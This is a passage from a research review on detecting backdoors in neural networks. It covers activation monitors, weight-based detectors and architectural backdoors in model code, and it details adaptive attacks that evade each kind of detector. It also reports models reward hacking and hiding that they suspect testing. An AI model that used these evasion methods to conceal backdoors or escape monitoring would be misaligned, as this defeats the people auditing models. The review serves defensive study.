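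All three monitors measure a correlate of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, discusses the objection that a probe can find a correlation without finding a cause, and replies that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism. That is a good reply if the correlation stays the same in use, but an attacker can look for cases where the behaviour occurs without the correlate. The monitor is reliable against an informed attacker only if no such cases exist.

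There are some reasons to expect a necessary link between a model's triggered behaviour and its activations. A model computes its output from its activations, so a trigger cannot change the output without first changing some activations. The behaviour may also require particular internal representations. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid representing the deception internally. If all deceptive behaviour depended on one direction in the activations, a probe along that direction would detect all of it.

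Experiments have found such traces for several kinds of bad behaviour. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score instead of doing the task. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes can detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. These results make a link more plausible, but they don't show that it is necessary, because a correlation can be strong in every model tested and still be possible to break.

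The argument from computation shows only that a triggered prompt must change the activations somewhere, which may not be where the monitor measures them. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a linear probe measures one direction, and changes in 4,095 other independent directions have no effect on its score. A more flexible monitor can detect changes in more directions, but it still has to learn from examples which changes indicate a trigger.

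The bad behaviour also doesn't have to involve the concept that the monitor looks for. A model backdoored to write security holes might have learned only that a certain kind of code follows a certain phrase, without representing the code as harmful or itself as deceptive. The sleeper agents' activations separated along directions derived from questions about helpfulness, but so many other directions worked that this is weak evidence that the models represented any intent.

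A monitor can miss information that is present in a model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined 20 models, each fine-tuned with one of five hidden concepts. Linear probes could identify the concept from the activations, even where translating those activations directly into the model's vocabulary did not reveal it. When a monitor detects nothing, the reason may therefore be only that the defender chose the wrong tool.

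An attacker who trains the model can try to make it behave as they want without producing the activations that a monitor detects. An attacker who can only send prompts to a finished model has to find inputs for which this already happens.

"Obfuscated activations" are activations that a monitor scores as harmless even though what it is meant to detect is clearly present. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that an informed attacker could evade probes, anomaly detectors and sparse autoencoders. Retraining the monitor did not put an end to evasion, but evasion lowered the model's performance on a harder task.

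The link was therefore not a necessary one for the monitors in those tests. The loss of performance suggests that there may be a weaker link, in which a model can hide what it is doing but then does difficult tasks less well. That would help a defender worried mainly about a backdoor that carries out skilled work, such as writing a complicated program, but it would help much less if the backdoor only had to make the model agree to a forbidden request. Different monitors might do better, though there are formal limits on what any monitor can detect while a model is running.

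### How far developers rely on these monitors

Developers already use activation monitors, mostly for problems other than backdoors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training a model to refuse such requests is not reliable enough by itself. The probes are meant to detect misuse that is present in the conversation, and examples of such misuse are easier to collect than examples of a secret trigger.

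Probes are not yet standard, even for detecting misuse. In November 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* listed three problems that keep developers from adopting them widely. One is accuracy, since legitimate security work can look very much like an attack. Another is the computation needed to score every token, which is practical only if developers build the probes into the software that runs the model.

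Anthropic also uses activations to examine models before release. Sparse autoencoders have taught its researchers a great deal, but their output still has to be interpreted (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The company's newer method trains one language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, because the training rewards descriptions for being useful in rebuilding the activations and doesn't directly reward them for being true.

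Developers have a growing reason to want such tools, because they may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood". Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

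## Finding backdoored models from their weights

An activation monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone triggers it, whereas a weight-based detector can check a model beforehand using only its parameters. Unless the attacker has changed the network's structure, the backdoor must be encoded in the weights, but it is hard to distinguish the weights responsible for it from those that produce the model's normal behavior.

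### The final-layer test

One of the simplest detectors looks only at the last layer of an image classifier. This layer has a row of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, and gives that class the score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

where $a$ stands for the activations of the layer before and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The network answers with the highest-scoring class.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argued that a backdoor tends to enlarge the weights in the final layer's row for the target class, the class the attacker wants the network to output. In most networks the activations $a$ are never negative, so each training image pushes up the weights in the row for its own label and pushes down the weights in the other rows. In a traffic-sign classifier, only speed-limit signs normally push up the speed-limit row, but if stickered signs of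 every kind are labeled as speed limits, they all push it up. A sticker covers little of a sign, so the activations still largely reflect the sign underneath. The row therefore has to give a high score to many kinds of input, and its weights tend to have an unusually large sum.

Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, decides whether the largest sum is suspicious. It compares the gap between the two largest sums with the whole range:

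$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}$$

Suppose a network has ten classes, with nine of the sums ranging from 1.0 to 2.0 and the tenth equal to 5.0. Then $Q = (5.0 - 2.0)/(5.0 - 1.0) = 0.75$. The critical value for ten classes at the 95% confidence level is about 0.47, so the test flags the network and identifies the tenth class as the target. If the tenth sum is 2.4 instead, $Q = 0.4/1.4 = 0.29$ and the network passes. An attacker can therefore evade the test by bringing the target row's sum close enough to the next largest, without making the row look average.

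Fields and colleagues tried the method on TrojAI models, using a threshold of 0.38. It caught 98% of the networks that had small coloured patches as triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo filter triggers, which alter the whole picture, were harder to detect. For these, the paper's table gives a miss rate of 16% at a false positive rate of 9%, although its text gives a miss rate of 2%. The test also failed on a network that guesses people's ages. The attack had raised the average weight of the target row, but that average had started unusually low.

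This reasoning depends on the trigger working on images of every class. A backdoor that works on images of only one class, like the selective backdoors of Tang and colleagues, should leave a weaker trace because images from fewer classes increase the weights in the target row.

Fields and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the network to keep the target row's average close to those of the other rows. The row then no longer stood out. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. A buyer would notice the lost accuracy only if they knew what accuracy to expect. The altered training also created a new pattern, visible in a plot, in which many weights in the target row had shifted to the same small negative value. The researchers did not build a detector for this pattern, and an attacker who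 learned of such a detector could try to remove the pattern too.

### Combining several signs in the final layer

The final-layer test did much worse on a wider range of attacks. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. The test found 64% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones.

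The formula for $s_k$ suggests why, since a network can raise the target class's score by enlarging the whole row of weights, raising the bias $b_k$, or changing only the weights that respond to the trigger. Yu and colleagues found that which of these happens depends on the trigger and the network's design. For example, in one network with a faint trigger blended into the whole image, the target class had the largest bias but ordinary-looking weights.

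Their own detector, DFBScanner, calculates up to 62 indicators from the final layer, including the average, spread and overall size of each row, the bias, and how much each row resembles the others. It combines these into a score for each class and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern for clean models. On the same models, it detected 97.2% of the backdoored ones with a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model. On a larger set with 382 clean models, the false positive rate was 4.2%.

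To choose the indicators and thresholds, the researchers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, which most defenders don't have. They therefore also searched a mixed pool of models for outliers without a preset threshold. This found 51 of 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. The clean models in the pool shared the backdoored models' designs and datasets, so a pool of unrelated downloads would probably be harder to search.

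In this comparison, the detector BARBIE found 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones, although Zhang and colleagues had reported that it raised fewer false alarms than its rivals. Yu and colleagues suspect that their clean models, trained from many different random starting points, were more varied than those BARBIE had been designed around.

An attack that hides in the activations can still be visible in the weights. DFBScanner detected all 44 networks backdoored with an adaptive patch designed to keep poisoned and clean activations from separating, and the older final-layer test detected 43. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) examined 12 attacks that hide the trigger in the image or the poison in the activations, and found that they leave prominent backdoor-related neurons. An attack that also limited changes to the parameters did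 better against the defences than any of the 12.

Yu and colleagues tested two attacks designed to evade DFBScanner. In one, the attacker penalises unusual weights and biases in the final layer during training. In the other, the attacker takes the final layer from a clean model and keeps it fixed, so the backdoor has to be in earlier layers. The losses in the table are in percentage points.

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Accuracy lost | Attack success lost |
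|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on unusual weights | CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Penalty on unusual weights | Traffic signs | 56.7% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Clean final layer | CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| Clean final layer | Traffic signs | 2.5% | 2.3 | 7.9 |

The clean final layer defeated the detector almost completely. Even the 11.7% detection rate on CIFAR-10 is not much above the 6.1% of clean models that DFBScanner wrongly flagged in that test. The clean final layer also lowered the backdoor's success rate more, but a backdoor still works after losing nine points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of DFBScanner can easily evade it, and say that a defender would then have to inspect other layers.

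### Training a detector on many models

Another approach is to collect many clean and backdoored models and train a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the overall size of the weights was no better than chance at identifying backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's) was right 64% of the time, so the sizes did contain some information.

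The detector does the same calculation as a linear probe, but on a model's weights instead of its activations, treating each weight as a separate measurement. A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, while the defender may have only a few hundred example models, so the method first selects the 1,000 weights that individually best separate backdoored models from clean ones.

The detector works much better if the defender prepares the weights first. If all the models started from the same published network, the defender subtracts that network's weights, leaving only what later training changed. The defender then divides each tensor by its standard deviation, which puts models with large and small changes on the same scale.

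The remaining preparation step handles the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and the weight in a given position will mean something different in each. Huster and colleagues tried several remedies, but none reliably beat sorting the numbers in each tensor, which keeps every value but discards its position. For example, tensors containing (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9).

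Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit-reading networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, which had been trained from random weights. On one TrojAI task, where the networks were fine-tuned versions of a common original, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for a ResNet, a common type of image network. Fine-tuned networks mostly keep their neurons in the original order, so sorting them discards useful information about position.

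Without sorting, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.89 in five of six TrojAI rounds, although competing teams had tailored their methods to each round. In the remaining round, on object detection, it scored 0.52. The triggers in that round's test models differed from those in the training models, and only one team scored above 0.8, by searching for the trigger itself. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, however, a detector that sorted the weights had an AUROC between 0.83 and 1.0 when trained on one kind of trigger and tested on another. The method generally needed about 50 example models of the same design.

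A related method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), avoids the problem of neuron order by using a model's outputs. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), the defender trains clean and backdoored "shadow models", runs queries through them, and trains a second network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their answers. Training also adjusts the queries to make the groups easier to distinguish. The defender then runs the same queries through the suspect model. MNTD has to run the model, so it is not strictly a weight-based detector, but it too depends on example backdoors that resemble the attacker's.

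### Large models and spare capacity

Several TrojAI teams built detectors from simple statistics of the weights, such as averages, extremes and singular values. One such detector had an AUROC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and a game-playing round, but 0.75 in object detection and 0.72 in a third malware round. It took about ten minutes to classify all the models in the first malware round, but 34 hours in the object detection round, where it computed far more features.

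Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has a set of reference models, but is much less effective on large, complex networks. They describe it as "susceptible to evasion attacks", in which an attacker alters the pattern of weights. Even when it correctly flags a model, it gives only a probability and not the trigger, so a buyer cannot easily prove that the model has a backdoor. They suggest using it to screen models and then searching the suspicious ones for a trigger, which takes much more computation.

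Backdoors are harder to find in the weights of large models because these models have spare capacity. A small network with a difficult task needs nearly all its weights for that task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. A large network with an easy task has many weights that hardly affect its performance, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes to many of them.

Suppose that a backdoor must add 5 to the target class's score, that every weight it uses multiplies an activation of 1, and that each weight varies between clean models with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the backdoor uses ten weights, each must change by 0.5, or ten standard deviations. If it uses 10,000, each must change by only 0.0005, or a hundredth of a standard deviation. Adding up all 10,000 weights would recover the full shift of 5, but if the weights vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation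 of $0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$ between clean models, as large as the shift. Even a detector that added up exactly the right weights would then have an AUROC of only about 0.76.

Backdoors are easier to detect when models share a starting point, because models fine-tuned from one original differ from each other much less than models trained from scratch. In the same calculation, if the standard deviation were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the shift would be ten times the natural variation and easy to detect. The TrojAI evaluators trained their models from scratch whenever they could, partly because fine-tuning from a single original made detection much easier.

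Some evidence suggests that backdoors are harder to detect in larger models, but it is not conclusive. One TrojAI team's detection accuracy fell as the models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. Some of that decline may come from having too few example models, because larger models yield more features and a classifier with more features needs more examples. Huster and colleagues found that backdoors in question-answering models were easier to detect in two less complex language models than in the larger RoBERTa. They propose that developers avoid using models with much more capacity than the task needs. This might work for a model that reads traffic signs, but it seems hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no single task.

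### How hard the attacker trains the backdoor

A detector that learns from examples may fail even if the attacker does nothing to disguise the weights. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied only how intensively the model learned from the poisoned data. They used RoBERTa to classify film reviews and hate speech, and the triggers were a rare word, a sentence and an unusual grammatical structure. "Moderate" training used typical settings. "Conservative" training used less poisoned data and smaller steps, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked reasonably well. "Aggressive" training took larger steps and continued long after that point.

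Three detectors then checked the models for backdoors. Two searched for the trigger, and the third was a classifier trained on statistics of each layer's weights, the approach that had won the Trojan Detection Challenge. Conservative training made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Aggressive training also did so in 12 of the 18. For hate speech, a change in training intensity cut the weight classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

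Aggressive training evaded the weight classifier better than conservative training did, even though it changes the weights more. The classifier had learned what moderately trained backdoors look like, and the aggressively trained models were too far from all its examples for it to detect. A detector that flagged any model with weights far from normal might have caught them.

Neither change did much harm to the attack or to the model's accuracy on clean text, which stayed between 91% and 95% throughout. The attack succeeded 74% to 91% of the time with conservative training, 75% to 98% with moderate training, and, in all but one case, 100% with aggressive training. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on backdoors of varying intensity. That should fix this weakness, but the defender would still have to guess what else an attacker might vary.

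### Fine-tuned language models

Many of the language models that people share are fine-tuned versions of a well-known original, which gives the defender a reference. Often the download contains only the difference. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on that leaves the original weights $W$ untouched and adds a change to them:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor is often a very simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains "cf", and that a simple rule should concentrate the change in one direction. The singular values of $\Delta W$ measure how strongly it acts along each of its separate directions. If they are 8, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 80% of the total,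 compared with 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

The detector calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, and a simple classifier uses the resulting 20 numbers to classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested it on adapters for three language models with two to three billion parameters. For each model, they trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each, all of which it classified correctly.

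A perfect score on 50 clean adapters is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%, which would be far too high for screening a site where backdoors are rare. The test adapters also had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar backdoors. The method also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that an attacker could try to spread the change over more directions, but they do not establish how much this would weaken the backdoor. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites another study of adapter detectors in which the AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

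Two papers from November 2026 try to find out what the backdoor does, or what triggers it, without any examples of backdoored models. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to list the words that a weight change affects most, and gave the one-page list to a language model along with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoors made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. One list, for example, showed that the fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every address in the sample tasks.

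The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the new address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47, so it was not just reacting to unusual words. But it missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters and all 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of the address. Running the model worked at least as well. When the list came from comparing the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on six ordinary tasks, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker.

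Khilar's method looks for the trigger by measuring how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tuning amplifies much the same tokens whatever the model is learning. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore ranks tokens by how unusual their scores are compared with those from a handful of clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger.

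Khilar then attacked the method. Some attempts to keep the backdoor out of the layers the method reads mostly failed, but after a more thorough version, the method succeeded on none of 16 models. In eight of those models, where random noise disguised the untouched layers, the backdoor still worked every time. Another attack trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method then failed on all eight models, while the backdoors worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. This attack had no measurable drawback for the attacker, unlike those that evaded the final-layer detectors.

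One reason may be that the backdoor does not depend on the trace. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, one backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time, so an attacker can alter the trace without disabling the backdoor. The trace was still present in all eight models, where the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines. The method failed because some other token scored higher elsewhere. A better rule for combining results from these places might find the trigger, but attacks had already broken three of Khilar's earlier rules for choosing where to look. When attackers construct the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data, some backdoors provably leave no difference in the weights for any rule to find.

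## Backdoors built into a network's structure

An attacker who controls a network's structure can put a backdoor in it without changing the weights. Engineers describe the structure as a computation graph, a diagram in which each box is an operation and each arrow carries numbers from one operation to the next. Some operations use weights, which training adjusts. Others, such as taking an average or picking the largest of several numbers, have no weights, so training doesn't change them. Developers write the graph as program code, called the model definition, and often copy it from a public site.

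An architectural backdoor is a part of the graph that links a trigger in the input to the output without relying on learned weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). In simplified form, a network with such a backdoor computes

$$F(x) = \big(1 - d(x)\big)\, f_\theta(x) + d(x)\, c$$

Here $f_\theta$ is an ordinary network with weights $\theta$, and $c$ is the output the attacker wants. The function $d$ is a fixed test that equals 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The output $F(x)$ is $f_\theta(x)$ when the trigger is absent and $c$ when it is present, whatever the weights are. Retraining changes only $\theta$, so it cannot remove the backdoor.

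### Survival after complete retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a cruder backdoor than this formula describes. When its trigger, a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard, appeared in the corner of an image, the backdoor disrupted the network's activations. This made the network's answer wrong but didn't let the attacker choose the answer. The researchers compared this backdoor with two stored in weights, one made with the poisoning method from *BadNets* and one made by editing a trained network's weights by hand.

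All three worked when the user ran the network as delivered. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. Each row shows the best of 50 trained networks, since an attacker could also pick the best.

| Backdoor | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
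| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The researchers then took networks trained on German traffic signs and retrained them on Belgian signs. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, and the poisoned one faded gradually, but the architectural one remained.

In the hardest test, the user kept only the structure, reset every weight to a random value and trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. This removed both weight-based backdoors, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to random guessing on faces with a checkerboard, and one network labelled all of them as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also made the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs.

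The attack had two other limitations. If the trigger test often responds to ordinary images during training, the network can learn to cancel its effect. The attacker also couldn't choose which wrong answer the network gave. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a variant that always produced the attacker's chosen class, even after complete retraining, but it needed an unusual output layer that is easier to spot.

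*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these limitations by showing that an architectural backdoor can respond to any trigger the attacker chooses without affecting other inputs. The researchers built 12 types and tested them on CIFAR-10. All 12 worked every time without lowering accuracy. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, and ten needed at most 22 extra lines of code.

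### Why tests of weights and training data miss it

Langford and colleagues also trained backdoored and ordinary networks from the same random starting point, and the resulting weights were identical to the last bit. No training image contains the trigger, so $d(x)$ is always 0 and training adjusts $\theta$ exactly as it would without the backdoor. A test that reads only these weights therefore cannot tell the two networks apart. There is also no poisoned training data for filters to find, and training a new network on clean data, the usual next step, leaves the backdoor in place.

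Activations can still show a trace of the backdoor, but only while the trigger is present, because that is when a signal has to reach the output. Some architectural backdoors send this signal through the network's own layers, where a monitor might detect it. Others send it along a separate path, and a monitor that reads only the layers this path bypasses would detect little unusual.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on the easier kind of backdoor. Their backdoors shift the activations at one layer of a model that handles images and text whenever the prompt contains a trigger. One made the model Qwen3-VL refuse harmless questions about pictures whenever the trigger was present. The monitor measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next and flags prompts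 whose pattern differs from that of clean inputs. It caught all 500 triggered prompts for Qwen3-VL, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. For BLIP, a smaller model used to search for images, it caught 92.4% of 1,500 triggered prompts, with a false positive rate of 9.9%.

The monitor could also help an operator identify the trigger. When the researchers removed the word that contributed most to the score, the alarm stopped for 98% of the triggered prompts on Qwen3-VL and 88% on BLIP. But these backdoors were not designed to evade the monitor. Briglia and colleagues note that an attacker could make smaller changes at several layers, or choose a change that keeps the usual similarity between layers, but they did not test either.

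### Whether people notice the extra code

The TrojAI evaluators, Reese and colleagues, considered architectural backdoors an easier problem than backdoors hidden in the weights, so they concentrated on the weights. They argue that most models follow well-known published designs, so a seller would have to justify any deviation, and that a buyer can check the architecture's definition fairly easily on delivery. They did not test how well buyers carry out such checks.

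Langford and colleagues tested whether people can spot a backdoor by reading the code. They recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department, mostly undergraduates and doctoral students. In the first part, participants looked at two model definitions for a minute each and said which they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose it 12 times out of 36. Their reasons were mostly familiarity, simplicity and coding style. This result is weak evidence about whether people notice backdoors, because the two models in a pair were different networks and participants may have preferred one for unrelated reasons. Stronger evidence is that participants rarely mentioned the backdoor code, and dismissed it when they did.

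In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors are and gave participants two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious. Participants identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews (37%) and were unsure about half of these. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models. The harmless code they suspected most often was a standard piece that downloads trained weights.

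Detection rates varied widely among the six backdoors. Two of them accounted for eight of the 11 successes, and reviewers found the other four in only three of 19 reviews. One of those four was disguised with foreign letters that look like a Latin "x". The editing software displayed a warning about the letters, but only one of six reviewers identified the backdoor. Langford and colleagues describe the results as anecdotal because the sample was small, and two minutes is much less time than a careful buyer would spend.

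The researchers also gave the six backdoored definitions to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard identified three of the six with each of two prompts, and two with a third prompt that included an example of a backdoor. Bard did slightly better than the human reviewers. GPT-3.5 identified one backdoor with one of the prompts and none with the others. When asked an open question about two clean networks, Bard also named four or five harmless components in each as suspicious. Both models are long obsolete, so these results probably understate what a current model could find.

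Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with 14 participants, including three from industry. Each received a clean and a backdoored definition of both Qwen3-VL and BLIP, and had 15 minutes to choose which definition of each model they preferred. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

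These studies show that reading unfamiliar code is an unreliable defence, but they don't refute Reese and colleagues' proposal to compare a model with a trusted original. Langford's participants had no original, and Briglia's had one but didn't know which of the versions it was. The backdoor code made up only 1% to 1.5% of each file, so a program that listed the differences between the versions would have greatly narrowed the search.

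### When a buyer has something to compare

The comparison works best for a standard network with a published definition. The buyer may not need to look for differences, since they can load the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the definition and discard the seller's code. This removes an architectural backdoor without harming the model if the same weights work equally well with and without the backdoor, as they did in the experiments of Langford and colleagues.

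The buyer still has to decide which copy to trust. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet-18 in a widely used library differs from both the original paper's design and a popular community version, so a difference is not by itself a sign of tampering. Many newer models come with their own code. Briglia and colleagues note that users of some models from Microsoft and Salesforce must allow the provider's code to run before the model will load. If the provider of such a model is the attacker, there may be no independent original to compare it with.

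A network designed by a program also has no published original to compare it with. Neural architecture search tries many graphs and keeps those that perform best. The results are often irregular and full of unexplained numbers, which makes an extra path harder to notice. It is less clear whether an attacker can make the search itself produce a backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried this, but the backdoors they found had little effect and disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes later work in which an attacker rewards the search for choosing graphs with a dormant shortcut. Ordinary training then supplies the weights that the shortcut needs.

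Checking a model's definition is not enough if the attacker controls the compiler, the program that translates the definition into instructions for a particular chip. ImpNet demonstrates an attack in which the compiler inserts the backdoor during translation, so the extra path exists only in the compiled model. A buyer would have to inspect the compiled graph, but compilers also rearrange graphs for legitimate reasons, so a graph without a backdoor may still look quite different from the definition.

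It is uncertain whether anyone has used an architectural backdoor outside research. According to the survey, the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 issues of all kinds, including apparent architectural backdoors in the graphs of some files. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these, so Childress and colleagues treat them as suspicious rather than confirmed.

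### Leaks between users

Most backdoors change only the answer to the input that carries the trigger. An architectural backdoor can also affect other users' requests. Servers often save time by running several users' requests through a model together, as a batch. The model should process each request separately, but a malicious graph can contain a path that carries data from one request to another.

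Childress and colleagues report on research showing that an attacker can use such a path to read, replace, or subtly bias a victim's output when their requests are in the same batch. The attacker only needs to send an ordinary-looking request to the same server. A buyer who tests the model on one input at a time would not discover the path, because it has no effect without a second request.

The same research found 269 publicly available models that leaked information between inputs in the same batch because of a badly designed operation, apparently without any attacker. A leak is therefore not proof of malice, though it needs fixing either way. Leaks may be easier to rule out than other architectural backdoors, because most models have no reason to combine different users' requests and an inspector can look for any path that does.

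### Defences

Graph inspection searches the computation graph for parts that should not be there, such as an extra layer, an unfamiliar operation or a shortcut from input to output. A program can list the differences from a reference graph if one is available, but otherwise the inspector needs a rule for what counts as suspicious.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed rejecting any network with a direct connection from input to output, because their backdoor needed one. Langford and colleagues then built a backdoor that avoids such a connection by reading the network's output scores. It responds to images that combine features of several classes. Only one of eight reviewers found it.

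Langford and colleagues suggest a broader rule, that inspectors concentrate on code that handles data at the few points in the graph where an attacker can interpret it without knowing what weights the user will train. These points include the raw input, the final output and any layers whose weights stay fixed. The rule covers both kinds of backdoor, but the researchers did not measure how often inspectors who follow it succeed. They also suggest banning long chains of operations without weights, with exceptions for the legitimate networks that use them. Drawing the graph may not help, because one popular tool shows only the parts that have weights and omits most architectural backdoors.

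Formal verification is meant to prove that no input can activate a hidden path. In practice, the proof covers only inputs very close to a chosen example, so it would not rule out a trigger that makes a larger change. Verifying large models also requires too much computation.

A verified build guards against tampering by the compiler. The developer keeps a reference graph, compares the compiled model with it, and signs the result so that users can detect later changes. This establishes where a model came from, but it doesn't help if the developer is the attacker or if the compiler used to make the reference was already compromised.

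An inspector who finds a suspect path can sometimes remove it easily. In the formula, for example, deleting the terms with $d$ leaves the ordinary network $f_\theta$ intact. Removal is harder when the path shares operations with normal processing or has several parts that look harmless on their own. Pruning, which removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, can disable simple backdoors, but an architectural backdoor may have no neurons to prune.

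A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Langford and colleagues put a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. The first layer changes the input, so the trigger no longer reaches the backdoor in the expected form. This disrupted the backdoors in their paper with little loss of accuracy. But the backdoors remained in the network, and the researchers did not test the defense against an attacker who knew about the extra layers and could look for a trigger that survives them.

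The evidence for other defences has the same gap. Childress and colleagues note that most public benchmarks consist of networks trained on poisoned data, while architectural backdoors appear only in small, improvised collections. There is therefore little basis for estimating how often graph inspection would catch an attacker who designed the graph to pass inspection.

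## Backdoors proved undetectable from the full model

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable can cover every detector of a given kind, including those not yet invented. Since 2022, researchers have used cryptography to prove that a dishonest trainer can give certain networks backdoors that no efficient detector will find, even with white-box access. But so far the proofs either apply to unusual networks or compare the backdoored model with an unusual kind of honest one, and some of the backdoors give their owner little power.

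### A test between two distributions

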